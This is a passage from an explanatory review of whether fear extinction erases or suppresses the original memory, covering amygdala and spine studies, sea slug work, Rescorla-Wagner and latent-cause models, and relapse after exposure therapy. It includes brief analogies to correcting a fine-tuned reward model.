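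More generally, artificial excitation can show that a trace is still able to drive behaviour, but the animal might never use that trace without help. Colón and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryan and co-workers in which a drug blocked the consolidation of a fear memory, the process that makes a new memory last. The animals no longer showed the fear, but stimulating the tagged cells restored it. Extinguished fear does return naturally, so animals evidently use some of what remains. But direct stimulation could draw on more of the old memory than any delay or change of chamber would.

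Recordings made without stimulation avoid this problem. *Memory Trace for Fear Extinction* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings by Herry and co-workers from the basal amygdala of animals going through extinction and renewal. Some cells, which Herry called fear neurons, responded to the tone when fear was high, while extinction neurons responded when it was low. The balance between the two groups shifted quickly as fear changed with the context. Trouche and colleagues found that after mice had lost their fear of a chamber, some basal amygdala cells that had been active in conditioning no longer responded, and the inhibitory synapses around their cell bodies had changed. Such a change might silence a fear cell while leaving intact the inputs that conditioning had strengthened.

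### Do the strengthened synapses weaken again?

The main evidence for erasure comes from synapses. In 2007 Kim, Choi and colleagues measured the synapses from the thalamus onto the lateral amygdala in slices of rat brain. Conditioning had strengthened these synapses, and extinction returned them to their earlier level, a reversal called depotentiation. A stimulation pattern that normally weakens such synapses had no further effect after extinction, as one would expect if extinction had already weakened them. Synapses weaken partly by withdrawing receptors from their surface, and a peptide that blocks this withdrawal prevented extinction when the rats received it during training. The peptide might also have blocked other changes in the amygdala, so this result does not prove that these particular synapses had to weaken.

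Nabavi and colleagues asked whether extinction consists only of weakening synapses. In their experiment, which Liu and colleagues describe, the cue was a train of light pulses that directly stimulated the fibres carrying sound into the lateral amygdala. After the cue was paired with shock, the animals feared it. One pattern of pulses, known to weaken synapses, then abolished the fear, and another, known to strengthen them, restored it. But when the team extinguished the fear in the ordinary way, by repeating the cue without shock, the strengthening pattern did not restore it.

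If extinction only weakened the synapses, strengthening them again should have restored the fear, as it had before. Something else must have been suppressing the response. But the synapses may have weakened as well, since a rat with both weaker synapses and new inhibition would also have stayed calm.

Later experiments examined the synapses that carry signals about a particular tone, and their results conflict. In animals trained to fear one tone and not another, the synapses on the pathway for the feared tone stayed strong after extinction. Artificially weakening that pathway did reduce the fear, so weakening synapses can remove a fear response, but extinction apparently had not worked that way. Another team used a fluorescent label to mark contacts made by auditory cortex cells that had been active during conditioning. At those contacts, the spines (small outgrowths of the receiving cell)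 grew after conditioning, shrank after extinction and grew again after a second conditioning. The results may differ because one team measured the strength of synapses and the other measured the shape of spines. Liu and colleagues conclude that some synapses probably weaken in extinction while others take part in new learning that suppresses the fear.

### One extinction session compared with three

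An and colleagues suspected that researchers disagreed because they had studied different stages of extinction. Most known signs of suppression came from animals that had undergone a single session, so the team looked for five of these signs in rats after one, two and three sessions of 15 or 20 tones, separated by rests.

They first recorded from 72 infralimbic cells in 19 rats. In the 14 rats that remembered extinction well, these cells had begun to respond to the tone by the start of the second session, but the response was gone in later tests. In the five rats that remembered it poorly, the cells never began to respond. Among 130 cells in the basal amygdala of another 27 rats, six behaved as extinction neurons after the first session but had stopped responding after the second. Six cells are a small sample for a claim about a whole class of neurons, but their pattern matched that of the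 infralimbic cells.

Slices from other rats showed the same rise and fall. Synapses from the basal amygdala onto intercalated cells were stronger than normal after one extinction session and normal again after further sessions. Inhibitory currents in the lateral amygdala weakened with conditioning, rose above normal after one extinction session and then returned to normal. On the surface of cells there, one component of the receptor for the brain's main inhibitory transmitter was at about 70% of the untrained level after conditioning, 120% after one extinction session and 80% after three.

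The fifth sign was that keeping fear low depended on the intercalated cells after one extinction session but not after three. A day after the last session, An and colleagues infused a toxin that destroyed more than half of these cells, and a week later they tested the rats with the tone in the extinction chamber. Among rats given one session, the 13 with lesions froze more than the 13 controls (p = 0.009). Among rats given three sessions, the 19 with lesions and the 15 controls did not differ (p = 0.98). The neighbouring central amygdala had lost no cells in either case.

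An and colleagues looked for erasure by stimulating the fibres from the thalamus and recording the resulting current in cells of the lateral amygdala. The slope in the table is the extra current for each unit of added stimulation, so a steeper slope means a stronger connection. The last column is calculated from the slopes.

| Training before the measurement | Cells | Mean slope (pA/μA) | Share of the conditioned increase that was gone |
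|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 5.28 | – |
| Conditioning only | 47 | 8.79 | 0% |
| One extinction session | 34 | 6.71 | 59% |
| Two extinction sessions | 22 | 5.63 | 90% |
| Three extinction sessions | 12 | 4.68 | 117% |

An and colleagues concluded that inhibition dominates early in extinction and erasure takes over later. The slopes only partly support that sequence. Most of the weakening had occurred by the end of the first session, when the slope was significantly below the conditioned level and no longer distinguishable from that of untrained rats. The slope kept falling after that, but the three extinction groups did not differ significantly. The clear change between one session and three was that the signs of suppression disappeared, and it is uncertain whether erasure also increased.

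The results after a single session may matter more for the dispute over erasure and suppression. The synapses had lost, on average, more than half of their added strength, yet destroying intercalated cells still brought back some fear. Erasure and suppression seem to have occurred together, as Delamater and Westbrook had proposed from behavioural evidence. They may even be steps in one process. An and colleagues suggest that activity from the infralimbic cortex could help trigger the weakening in the lateral amygdala, because those synapses weaken only if the receiving cell is sufficiently active. They also cite brain scans of people in exposure therapy, whose prefrontal activity rose during treatment and later returned to baseline while their amygdala activity stayed low.

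These results call for caution for several reasons. Every slope is an average over cells that the experimenters chose without knowing whether they were involved in the memory. Each row of the table comes from different rats, so nobody watched a given synapse strengthen and weaken. The strength of conditioning also differed between the experiments, so An and colleagues warn against comparing them closely. They looked for five signs of suppression that earlier researchers had found after a single session, and would have missed a form of suppression that develops only later. They also raise the possibility that a second round of inhibition may have switched off the first, in which case the signs of suppression might also return.

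The greatest difficulty is that fear can return after many sessions of extinction, as An and colleagues concede. They suggest that the original memory may survive elsewhere, such as in the prefrontal cortex, after its trace in the amygdala is gone, or that the amygdala synapses may be reset but remain easier to strengthen again, so the brain can rebuild the trace. The second explanation would explain rapid reacquisition better than renewal, because renewed fear can appear on the first tone in another chamber, which leaves little time for rebuilding. An and colleagues tested their lesioned rats only in the extinction chamber, so they could not tell whether the rats with reset synapses would have frozen elsewhere.

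A synapse can therefore return to its original strength in an animal that still remembers. Comparing a reward model's weights before and after fine-tuning would pose a similar difficulty, since one layer's weights could return to their old values while another layer's still encoded the error.

### Spines that come back changed

Researchers must kill an animal to slice its brain, so they get only one measurement per brain. With a microscope aimed through a small window in the skull, they can follow the same spines in a living mouse for days. Most spines carry a synapse, so tracking which ones appear and disappear gives a rough record of the connections a cell has gained and lost.

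Lai, Franke and Gan reported in 2012 that conditioning removes spines from cells in the frontal association cortex, an area that combines signals from the senses and the amygdala. Extinction made new spines grow very close to where the lost ones had been. Xu, Adler and colleagues (2019), in *Fear conditioning and extinction induce opposing changes in dendritic spine remodeling*, found the same in the motor cortex. They trained two groups of nine mice, each with a different tone. The more spines a mouse lost after conditioning, the more it froze (r = 0.79), and the more spines it grew after extinction, the less it froze (r = −0.84). In the auditory cortex, by contrast, spines appear during conditioning and disappear during extinction.

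When a lost spine regrows in almost the same place, this suggests that the original change was undone, but does not prove it. An image of a spine does not show which cell is on the other side, so the new spine may connect to the same cell as before or to a different one. Xu and colleagues also call the reversals found in the earlier work partial.

In *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also measured how active the regrown spines were. They imaged the frontal association cortex of mice before conditioning, an hour after it, two days later and after two days of extinction. A red protein showed the shape of each spine, and a calcium-sensitive one showed how active it was while the mouse heard the tone. They counted a spine as regrown if it appeared within 0.7 micrometres of one that conditioning had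 removed.

In mice that had undergone extinction, activity in the 22 regrown spines fell when the tone played. It did not fall in 36 other new spines on the same kind of cell, or in response to a different tone. In mice without extinction, regrown spines showed no such drop, but there were only seven. On branches where more of the lost spines had regrown, the whole branch's response to the tone fell further.

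The regrown spines showed a drop in activity that Li and colleagues did not find in spines before the mouse learned anything. The structure had partly returned to its earlier state but worked differently, and they conclude that extinction involves both unlearning and new learning. There were few regrown spines, so a larger sample could easily change the details. The researchers took their last images within an hour of the final session, so the work does not show whether these spines persist or what happens to them if fear returns.

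The position of a connection is therefore weaker evidence about erasure than its strength, and its response to the cue is more informative than either. A researcher who only counted spines would have seen a reversal here and could have missed the new learning.

### The case for erasure in a sea slug

In experiments on mammals, one can always object that the memory survives in some other brain region. That objection is weaker for *Hermissenda*, a sea slug with about 20,000 neurons. The slug normally crawls towards light. After an experimenter repeatedly pairs light with fast rotation, which the slug experiences as turbulence, it starts later and moves more slowly. One of the main sites of this learning is the type B photoreceptor, a cell in the eye that fires faster in response to light after training.

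Richards and colleagues reported in 1984 that extinction appeared to erase the memory in both the slug's behaviour and these cells. Few researchers had reported such a result before, and it contradicted the prevailing view. Cavallo, Hamilton and Farley (2014) tested it more rigorously in *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*. They gave slugs 50 pairings of light and rotation on each of two days. Fifteen minutes after the last pairing, 40 of the slugs began extinction with 25 presentations of light alone, while 29 had no extinction. A control group of 14 received light and rotation at random.

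By the next day the extinguished slugs crawled towards light about as readily as the controls, and still did after 48 and 72 hours. Rotating another 18 extinguished slugs five times before each of the first two tests did not reinstate the old slowness. The photoreceptors had also recovered. A day after training they fired 7.23 times a second in conditioned slugs, 5.96 times in untrained ones and 5.15 times in extinguished ones, though the last figure comes from only four cells.

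Erasure is the simplest explanation, but Cavallo and colleagues list others. Extinction began so soon after the second day's training that it may have prevented part of the memory from consolidating rather than erased it. When they waited 23 hours, the same 25 presentations had no effect, and removing the slowness took up to 150 presentations over three days. The slowness had not returned 21 hours after the last session, but they did not try reinstatement in these slugs. They also could not rule out inhibitory learning, which the slug is capable of, although they would have expected such inhibition to fade and the response to recover.

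Cavallo and colleagues left out some tests of relapse. They did not test renewal because previous attempts to teach slugs about a context had mostly failed. An animal that barely registers its context may show no renewal even if it has kept the old memory. They found no spontaneous recovery at 72 hours, when the extinguished slugs did not differ significantly from the controls. But the p-values on the two measures of speed were 0.075 and 0.061, so a small recovery could have gone undetected.

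Relearning would be a more sensitive test. Earlier work had shown that a slug that has forgotten its training over time can still relearn it unusually fast, so the species can hold a memory that its crawling does not reveal. Cavallo and colleagues did not check whether slugs that had undergone extinction relearned faster than untrained slugs learned.

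## Mathematical models of extinction and relapse

A mathematical model of extinction specifies what the animal stores and what a trial without shock changes. It then predicts how much of the original learning survives and how much fear should return in a given test. These predictions depend heavily on details that a verbal theory can leave vague, such as whether the animal treats the chamber as a predictor of shock.

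### Learning from prediction errors

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard model of conditioning in 1972. In it, every stimulus has a weight w, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. The animal's prediction on any trial is the sum of the weights of all the stimuli present. After the trial, the weight of each of those stimuli changes by

change in w = λ × (y − ŷ)

where y is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not, ŷ is the summed prediction, and λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The weights of absent stimuli stay as they were. Engineers can train a simple linear network with the same rule.

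Suppose the tone is the only stimulus and λ is 0.3. The tone's weight starts at 0, so the error on the first shock is 1 and the weight rises to 0.3. The next error is 0.7, which raises the weight to 0.51, and with more pairings it approaches 1. In extinction y is 0, so each trial removes 30% of the remaining weight. Starting from 1, the weight falls to 0.7, then 0.49, and is below 0.03 after ten trials.

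In the Rescorla-Wagner model without the chamber, extinction returns the tone's associative strength to its starting value, and the animal keeps no record that the tone ever predicted shock. This version treats extinction as pure unlearning, which relapse contradicts, so many researchers have discounted the model. Paskewitz and colleagues reply that the objection applies only to the version that leaves out the chamber. Rescorla and Wagner included the chamber in their own paper.

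### The chamber as a second predictor

Suppose a rat hears the tone and receives shocks in chamber A. The tone and the chamber are both present on every trial, so if the rat learns about them at the same rate, each gets half of the correction. Training ends when each has reached 0.5 and the prediction is 1.

The experimenter then plays the tone without shock in chamber B, which starts with a weight of zero. The prediction there is 0.5, which is too high, so the weights of the tone and chamber B fall at the same rate. Learning stops when the tone's weight reaches 0.25 and B's reaches −0.25, because the prediction, which is their sum, is then zero. B has become a conditioned inhibitor, a stimulus with a negative weight that works as a safety signal.

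The rat now predicts no shock when it hears the tone in B. Back in A, the prediction is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. In a new chamber C, it is 0.25. Extinction has erased half of the tone's weight, and B's inhibition cancels the other half while the rat is in B. An error-correcting rule can therefore produce both partial erasure and renewal without a separate memory of extinction.

The rule also implies that extra extinction trials have no effect once the prediction reaches zero. B's inhibition then cancels the tone's remaining weight, so there is no error left to reduce that weight. This would explain why renewal can survive more than 160 extinction trials in experiments that Bouton cites.

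In this example, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the rat enters B, before any extinction, whereas real rats usually lose little of their fear when they move to a new chamber. Paskewitz and colleagues avoid much of this problem by including the pauses between trials, when the rat sits in A with no tone and no shock. The pauses lower A's weight, so the tone accounts for more of the prediction. The table compares the example above with one in which the pauses have left the tone at 0.8 and A at 0.2. For simplicity, it leaves out any further effect of pauses during extinction.

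| Contexts of training, extinction and test | Prediction if tone = 0.5 and A = 0.5 after training | Prediction if tone = 0.8 and A = 0.2 after training |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| ABC | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| AAB | 0 | 0.30 |
| No extinction, test in A | 1 | 1 |
| No extinction, test in a new chamber | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In both columns, the three kinds of renewal fall in the order that experimenters have found, and the second column also allows some AAB renewal. AAB was again the weakest in Paskewitz and colleagues' full simulations, but only slightly. Extinction in a separate chamber halves the tone's weight in both columns because the learning rates for chambers and tones are assumed to be equal. A rat that learned faster about chambers than about tones would keep more of its original fear.

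The same arithmetic explains reinstatement. Shocks given in B without the tone raise B's weight, so the tone becomes frightening again in B, while shocks given in another chamber do not change B's weight. But the rule cannot explain why, in Bouton's experiment, a more dangerous chamber raised fear of an extinguished cue and not of a weakly trained one, since the chamber's weight should have added the same amount to both predictions.

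B can be any feature, not just a chamber, that was absent during the original training and is present during correction. Such a feature can absorb part of the correction. In a fine-tuned reward model, it might be a style of prompt found only in the new examples.

### Predicting less than no shock

In the 1972 version of the rule, the sum of the weights can be negative, and whether the tone's weight survives depends on this.

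Because B has a negative weight, a rat sitting in B between tones predicts a shock value below zero. No shock arrives, so the error is positive and moves B's weight back towards zero. When the tone next sounds, B's remaining inhibition no longer cancels the tone's weight, so there is a new error and the tone loses more weight.

If λ is 0.3, the tone's weight starts at 1, B's starts at 0 and one such pause follows every trial, the tone's weight falls to 0.70 after one extinction trial, 0.34 after five, 0.17 after ten and 0.04 after twenty. B's inhibition is strongest on the second trial and then fades. So even with the chamber included, the original rule erases almost all of the tone's weight if extinction continues long enough.

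Paskewitz and colleagues replace any negative prediction with zero. An empty chamber B then produces no error and keeps its inhibition, so the tone's weight never falls below 0.5, however many trials follow. In support, they cite an experiment by Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla, who trained two cues as safety signals and then repeatedly presented one of them alone. That cue still reduced the response to a feared cue as much as the other did, although the 1972 rule predicts that it would lose this effect.

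The 1972 version resembles the sequence An and colleagues proposed for the rat amygdala, with inhibition early in extinction and erasure later. But if the 1972 version were right, renewal should disappear after long extinction, and Bouton's examples show that renewal often persists.

### Does the extinction chamber become a safety signal?

If B has a weight of −0.25, experimenters should be able to detect it in two ways. In a summation test, they present a different feared cue in B, where the rat should fear it less than elsewhere. In a retardation test, they give shocks in B and measure how quickly the rat comes to fear the chamber. The rat should learn slowly, because B's weight has to rise back to zero before B can predict danger.

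Polack, Laborda and Miller (2012), in *Extinction context as a conditioned inhibitor*, used both tests on rats, measuring fear by how much it interrupted their licking. In their first experiment the extinction chamber passed both tests, though spacing the trials out weakened the effect in the summation test. Their second experiment ruled out the possibility that rats had learned slowly about the chamber simply because it was familiar. This time the chamber was inhibitory only if the extinction trials had come close together. The basic model of Paskewitz and colleagues does not explain this dependence on spacing, because it does not predict that extra time in an empty chamber weakens inhibition. They also assume that animals learn less about familiar stimuli, to help explain when experimenters can detect the inhibition.

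Studies of people have found even less support. In *Extinction may not result in occasion setting*, Nelson, Balea and colleagues ran two experiments in which people learned to predict outcomes and one that measured their behaviour. An extinguished stimulus recovered some of its effect in a second context, whether or not another stimulus had been extinguished there. If the second context had become a general safety signal, it should have suppressed the response. In the third experiment, extinguishing one stimulus in a context did not change responding there to a stimulus that had never been extinguished.

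These results matter because, in the worked example, the tone's remaining weight equals B's inhibition. If B has no inhibition, a rat that is calm in B must have a tone weight of zero and should also be calm in C, so the simple version of the model cannot explain renewal in a new place.

The chamber might instead be an occasion setter, a stimulus that changes the meaning of another stimulus without itself signalling danger or safety. Occasion setters typically influence some other cues besides the one they were trained with. *Extinction Contexts Fail to Transfer Control* tested for this in four experiments. In three, people judged how likely certain foods were to cause stomach trouble in different restaurants. In the fourth, they played a game set in different galaxies, where lights signalled when to stop firing. The extinction contexts' control did not transfer to other cues. Nelson and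 colleagues also found that the extinction context did not behave as an occasion setter.

People and rats may therefore learn something in extinction that is specific to a particular cue in a particular place. Paskewitz and colleagues can represent this by giving a weight to each combination of stimuli. The weight for tone-in-B applies only when the tone and chamber B are both present. If this combination acquires much of the inhibition, B itself acquires little, and a summation test with another cue could easily fail to detect B's share. The model can then also explain why rats showed more fear when each of two cues was tested in the chamber where the other had undergone extinction. The tone still loses part of its own weight, so extinction in this model still partly erases the original learning.

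The same change creates a new problem. If combinations also gain weight during training, the rat should learn about tone-in-A. If the prediction of 1 is shared equally among the tone, the chamber and the combination, moving the rat to B would immediately cut its fear to a third, an even larger drop than in the first example. Paskewitz and colleagues suggest that animals might start to notice combinations only after predictions from single stimuli have failed, as the tone's does in extinction. This would fit the evidence better, and it closely resembles Bouton's proposal that context matters once a cue has acquired a second meaning.

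### Adding the passage of time

None of the versions so far produces spontaneous recovery. Weights change only when the animal encounters the stimuli, and a rat in its home cage encounters neither the tone nor the chamber. After two weeks there, the tone's weight would still be 0.25 and B's would still be −0.25, so the rat would still predict no shock in B.

For fear to recover spontaneously, the inhibition has to fade while the fear lasts. If all weights faded at the same rate, the tone's weight and B's weight would still add up to zero (0.125 and −0.125 after shrinking by half, for example). Paskewitz and colleagues therefore add a term that removes a fraction ρ of every negative weight at each time step and leaves positive weights unchanged. With ρ at 0.002, the value they use to simulate spontaneous recovery, B's weight would shrink from −0.25 to about −0.03 over 1,000 time steps, and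 the prediction for the tone in B would rise from zero to about 0.22.

An experiment by Hendersen that they cite supports this asymmetry. Rats learned that one cue signalled shock and another signalled safety. They feared the danger cue as much after 35 days as after one day. But when the safety cue accompanied the danger cue, they were more afraid after the longer delay, so they had apparently partly forgotten what the safety cue meant.

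The recovered prediction cannot exceed the weight that the tone kept through extinction. When training, extinction and testing take place in one chamber, as they did for Quirk's rats, equal learning rates for the tone and the chamber would leave the tone with at most half of the original prediction. Yet Quirk's rats recovered 100% of their freezing. The model fits this result only if half the prediction was enough to produce as much freezing as before, or if the rats learned more about the chamber than about the tone during extinction.

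Decay of the chamber's inhibition also fails to explain Rescorla's finding that an animal responds more to whichever of two cues was extinguished earlier. Both cues share the chamber, so the decay should affect them equally. Paskewitz and colleagues reproduced the result in a preliminary simulation by giving each cue its own inhibition, which they added by hand at the start of extinction. They concede that this is not a proper solution. They also suggest splitting every weight into an excitatory part that lasts and an inhibitory part that decays, so that each cue would hold both kinds of learning.

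The simpler version predicts that a delay should increase fear much more in the extinction chamber than elsewhere, because it attributes spontaneous recovery to the fading of that chamber's inhibition. Paskewitz and colleagues believed nobody had tested this unusual prediction. In the worked example, waiting raises the prediction in B from zero to 0.22 but leaves it at 0.25 in C. Existing evidence counts against a complete lack of effect outside B, since responding recovers more after a delay and a change of chamber together than after either alone. Inhibition attached to the cue could explain this, because it would carry over to the new chamber and fade there too.

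### Inferring a hidden situation

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a surprise always changes the weights of the stimuli that produced it. An animal might instead conclude that circumstances have changed and that its old expectation was right for the old ones. Dunsmoor and colleagues describe this as creating a new state with its own value rather than lowering the old value.

*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into equations. The learner in the model assumes that on each trial a hidden situation, or latent cause, determines which stimuli appear and whether a shock follows. The tone has a separate weight in each situation. When the tone comes without a shock, the learner can lower the tone's weight in the old situation or attribute the trial to a new situation in which the tone is harmless. It does some of each, in proportion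 to how probable each situation is.

The learner begins with a prior, which is how probable each situation was before the trial's events:

- prior for an old situation ∝ the sum, over every earlier trial attributed to it, of 1 / (time since that trial)
- prior for a new situation ∝ α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is a constant that sets how readily the learner assumes that a new situation has begun. Recent trials count most, so the learner expects situations to persist. Each trial attributed to an old situation also adds to that situation's weight, so the learner prefers to explain events with few situations.

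The learner then considers how well each situation predicted what happened. This is the likelihood:

likelihood of the outcome ∝ exp(−(y − w)² / 2σ²)

Here w is the tone's weight in the situation and σ² is how much the learner expects outcomes to vary by chance. A similar term covers the stimuli, but it makes little difference while the tone and chamber stay the same. Multiplying each situation's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products over all situations, gives the posterior, which is the probability of that situation given the trial.

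Suppose a rat has had five tone-shock pairings, one time step apart, and the tone's weight has reached 0.9. One step later, the tone sounds without a shock. The prior for the old situation is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 before scaling. With illustrative values of 0.1 for both α and σ², the calculation is as follows.

| | Old situation (w = 0.9) | New situation (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, before scaling | 2.28 | 0.10 |
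| Relative likelihood of no shock | 0.017 | 1 |
| Product | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Posterior probability | 28% | 72% |

Before the trial, the old situation had a probability of 96%. A single missing shock made the new situation more likely, because the learner had been so confident that the shock would come.

The weight in each situation then changes by the learning rate times the prediction error times the probability of that situation. At a learning rate of 0.3, the tone's old weight falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the tone as the only stimulus, would lower it to 0.63. If the learner expects less chance variation, with σ² at 0.05, the old situation's probability drops below 1% and the old weight stays at 0.90, so the rat would become calm without unlearning the old association.

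A milder surprise can weaken the old memory more. If training had left the tone's weight at 0.5, with everything else as in the table, the old situation would keep a probability of 87%, and the weight would fall by 0.13 instead of 0.08. A moderate error is therefore the most effective for unlearning, because it is large enough to change the weight but too small to suggest a new situation. Gradual extinction is a treatment meant to use this effect by keeping the change mild.

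Gershman and colleagues' full model repeats the cycle of inference and correction up to three times between trials. Evidence for a new situation can also build up over trials, so with some settings the model unlearns a little at the start of extinction and then forms a separate memory. According to Dunsmoor and colleagues, the psychologist Gregory Razran proposed a similar sequence in 1956.

### How fear returns in the latent-cause model

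Spontaneous recovery comes from the prior, which changes with time. Suppose the rat has five extinction trials straight after its five pairings and attributes all the extinction trials to the new situation. If the learner ignores the possibility of a third situation, then one step after the last trial the prior probability is 22% for the training situation and 78% for the extinction situation. After 100 steps the probabilities are 49% and 51%, because both sets of trials are then almost equally old. If the tone's weight in the training situation is still 0.9, the expectation of shock rises from 0.20 to 0.44 without any change to either memory.

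Renewal depends on the part of the likelihood that covers the stimuli. Chamber A was present in the training situation and absent in the extinction situation, so when the learner returns to it, the chamber is evidence that the training situation is back. The model explains renewal without inhibition or a safety signal, so the failed searches for inhibition are less of a problem for it.

Gershman and colleagues infer that spontaneous recovery should never be complete, and they acknowledge that a few reports of complete recovery contradict the model. Quirk's result looks especially hard to reconcile with it. After a very long delay, the prior probability of each situation approaches its share of the trials. If Quirk's rats attributed all 20 extinction tones to a new situation, the probability of the training situation, which had seven pairings, could reach only 7/27, or about 26%. The model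 converts expectation into freezing through an S-shaped curve, so freezing need not return to exactly 26% of its original level, but a complete return remains hard to explain.

Evidence about the parameter α gives the model some independent support. Researchers' estimates of α for individuals predicted their spontaneous recovery. Gershman and colleagues had earlier argued that young animals and animals with hippocampal damage have a low α, so they should tend to attribute extinction to the old situation and unlearn the fear. Dunsmoor and colleagues report that rats with hippocampal lesions do show less renewal. But a rat that cannot tell one chamber from another would also show less renewal, even with its old memory intact.

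Paskewitz and colleagues point out that blocking is also hard to explain with latent-cause models. In blocking, animals learn little about a new cue when the experimenter adds it to one that already predicts shock. The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this easily, since a shock that the first cue predicts produces no error.

### What each model leaves in memory

In some models, extinction does not weaken the old link at all. Werne, Chadwick and Seriès (2026), in *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, simulated fear of places in a network with separate groups of amygdala cells that promote and inhibit fear. An unexpected shock strengthens synapses onto the cells that promote fear. When an expected shock does not come, synapses onto the cells that inhibit fear strengthen, and those onto the cells that promote it stay the same. The model reproduces renewal. It can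 also lose synapses during simulated sleep, when weak synapses onto both groups disappear and strong ones settle at a standard strength.

| Model | The tone's (or place's) old value after long extinction | What keeps fear low |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner, tone only | Gone | Nothing |
| Rescorla-Wagner with the chamber, negative predictions allowed | Almost gone | Inhibition by the chamber at first, then very little |
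| Rescorla-Wagner with the chamber, no negative predictions | Partly erased | Inhibition by the chamber or by the combination of tone and chamber |
| The same model with decaying inhibition | Partly erased | Inhibition that fades with time |
| Latent-cause model, after a sharp change | Mostly intact | The inference that another situation is active |
| Bouton's retrieval account | Intact | An inhibitory link that depends on context |
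| Werne and colleagues' network | Intact, unless sleep removes weak synapses | Separate cells that inhibit fear |

The most useful experiment for distinguishing these models would vary the size of the prediction error. In the basic Rescorla-Wagner model, a larger error always produces more unlearning on that trial. In the latent-cause model, unlearning rises with the error up to a point and then falls. However, Paskewitz and colleagues can reproduce one benefit of gradual extinction with a model in which the rat shifts its attention between the tone and the chamber, so an experimenter would also have to measure or control attention.

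Comparing extinguished animals with animals that were never extinguished would also help, provided the original fear was moderate. With equal learning rates, the chamber version of Rescorla-Wagner predicts that extinguished animals will expect shock half as strongly as the others in a new chamber, and less strongly even in the training chamber. The incomplete renewal that Bouton and King found fits partial erasure, but a latent-cause learner could behave the same way if it were still unsure which situation it was in. The experimenter would need to remove that doubt with enough reminders of training, without giving the rat new pairings to learn from.

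Razran proposed that extinction begins with unlearning and that a separate memory forms later. If so, most of any erasure should happen in the early trials. An and colleagues' slices are consistent with this, since most of the weakening occurred in the first session. The signs of suppression later disappeared, and neither the latent-cause model nor the version of Rescorla-Wagner without negative predictions explains why further extinction trials would make the suppression disappear.

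## Attempts to make extinction permanent

If extinction always leaves the old learning intact, no schedule of correction should prevent every form of relapse. A better schedule might strengthen the suppression or extend it to more places, but some test should still bring the old response back. Researchers have tried many schedules, mostly to improve anxiety treatment, and several have reduced one form of relapse. One schedule seemed at first to prevent every form, but that result has often failed to replicate.

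### Relapse after therapy

Exposure therapy is the clinical counterpart of extinction. A person who fears dogs, for example, spends time near dogs until the fear declines. Therapists often combine exposure with other parts of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), such as learning to question frightening thoughts. The best estimates of relapse are for CBT as a whole.

Levy, O'Bryan and Tolin (2021) estimated a relapse rate of 14% from 17 articles covering 337 patients with anxiety and related disorders. Lorimer, Kellett and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of relapse and recurrence following cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety-related disorders*, found a rate of 23.8% in a smaller set of studies, ranging from 13% for social anxiety to 42% for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

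Part of the gap may come from how researchers define relapse. Levy and colleagues found lower rates in studies that counted only patients who again met the full criteria for a diagnosis. Lorimer and colleagues included only studies that had looked for predictors of relapse. Two pairs of their nine studies shared patients, and only three of the nine were of exposure therapy specifically. The studies with some of the longest follow-ups, up to 14 years, had some of the lowest rates. If fear kept recovering with time, one would expect higher rates in those studies, but the studies also differed in the disorders they covered and in how they defined relapse.

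These rates show that relapse is a real problem for a minority of patients, but they are poor evidence about what therapy does to a memory. A patient who stays well may still have the old fear memory but have kept meeting dogs that did not bite, which is further extinction, and one who relapses may have been bitten again. The laboratory model also matches many patients' histories only loosely. According to Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, only 18% to 57.5% of people with a specific phobia can recall an event that might have conditioned it.

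### Retrieval before extinction

One attempt to make extinction permanent grew out of experiments on amnesia. In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis reminded rats of a learned fear by briefly presenting the cue, then immediately passed an electric current through their brains. The rats later showed little fear of the cue. In 2000, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux produced a similar loss with a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The usual explanation is that retrieving a memory can make it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. Interfering during those hours would damage the memory itself.

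Marie Monfils and her colleagues reasoned in 2009 that new information might enter the memory during the same period. They conditioned rats to fear a tone and, a day later, played it once without shock. Some rats then began ordinary extinction within an hour, and others waited six hours. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* that the rats that began within an hour showed no spontaneous recovery, reinstatement or renewal. Fear returned in the rats that waited six hours. Monfils and her colleagues concluded that extinction had rewritten the original memory instead of adding a second one.

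Daniela Schiller and others, including Monfils, reported a similar result in people in 2010. They paired one coloured square with a mild shock to the wrist on 37.5% of its appearances and never paired a second square with a shock. The next day, one group saw the first square once as a reminder, waited ten minutes and then began extinction. A second group waited six hours after the reminder, and a third began extinction without one. A day later, fear returned in the second and third groups but not in the first. Some of the participants came back a year later for a reinstatement test, and fear again returned only in the second and third groups.

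If the finding were sound, it would be strong evidence that the timing of a correction determines whether it suppresses the old error or rewrites it. But the procedure differs surprisingly little from ordinary extinction. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) point out in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* that the reminder is itself a trial without shock, so the only change is a ten-minute gap after the first trial.

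Other laboratories soon obtained conflicting results. *Are fear memories erasable?* describes two studies in which Kindt and Soeter used pictures of spiders as cues and found that the reminder did not prevent fear from returning. Chalkia and colleagues list both successes and failures in people, and six of each in animals. They also describe a 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto, which found no significant benefit for fear in animals, where the effect had first appeared. In people it found a small to moderate benefit, which Carpenter and colleagues give as 0.40 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to show larger effects, a common sign that small studies with negative results have gone unpublished. However, a statistical check for unpublished studies indicated no correction.

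#### The registered replication

None of the failed replications had copied Schiller's procedure exactly, so the differences might explain why they failed. Chalkia and colleagues therefore repeated the two most important conditions, the ten-minute reminder and no reminder. Their study was a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the result before data collection began. They aimed for 62 people in each group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.53 standard deviations.

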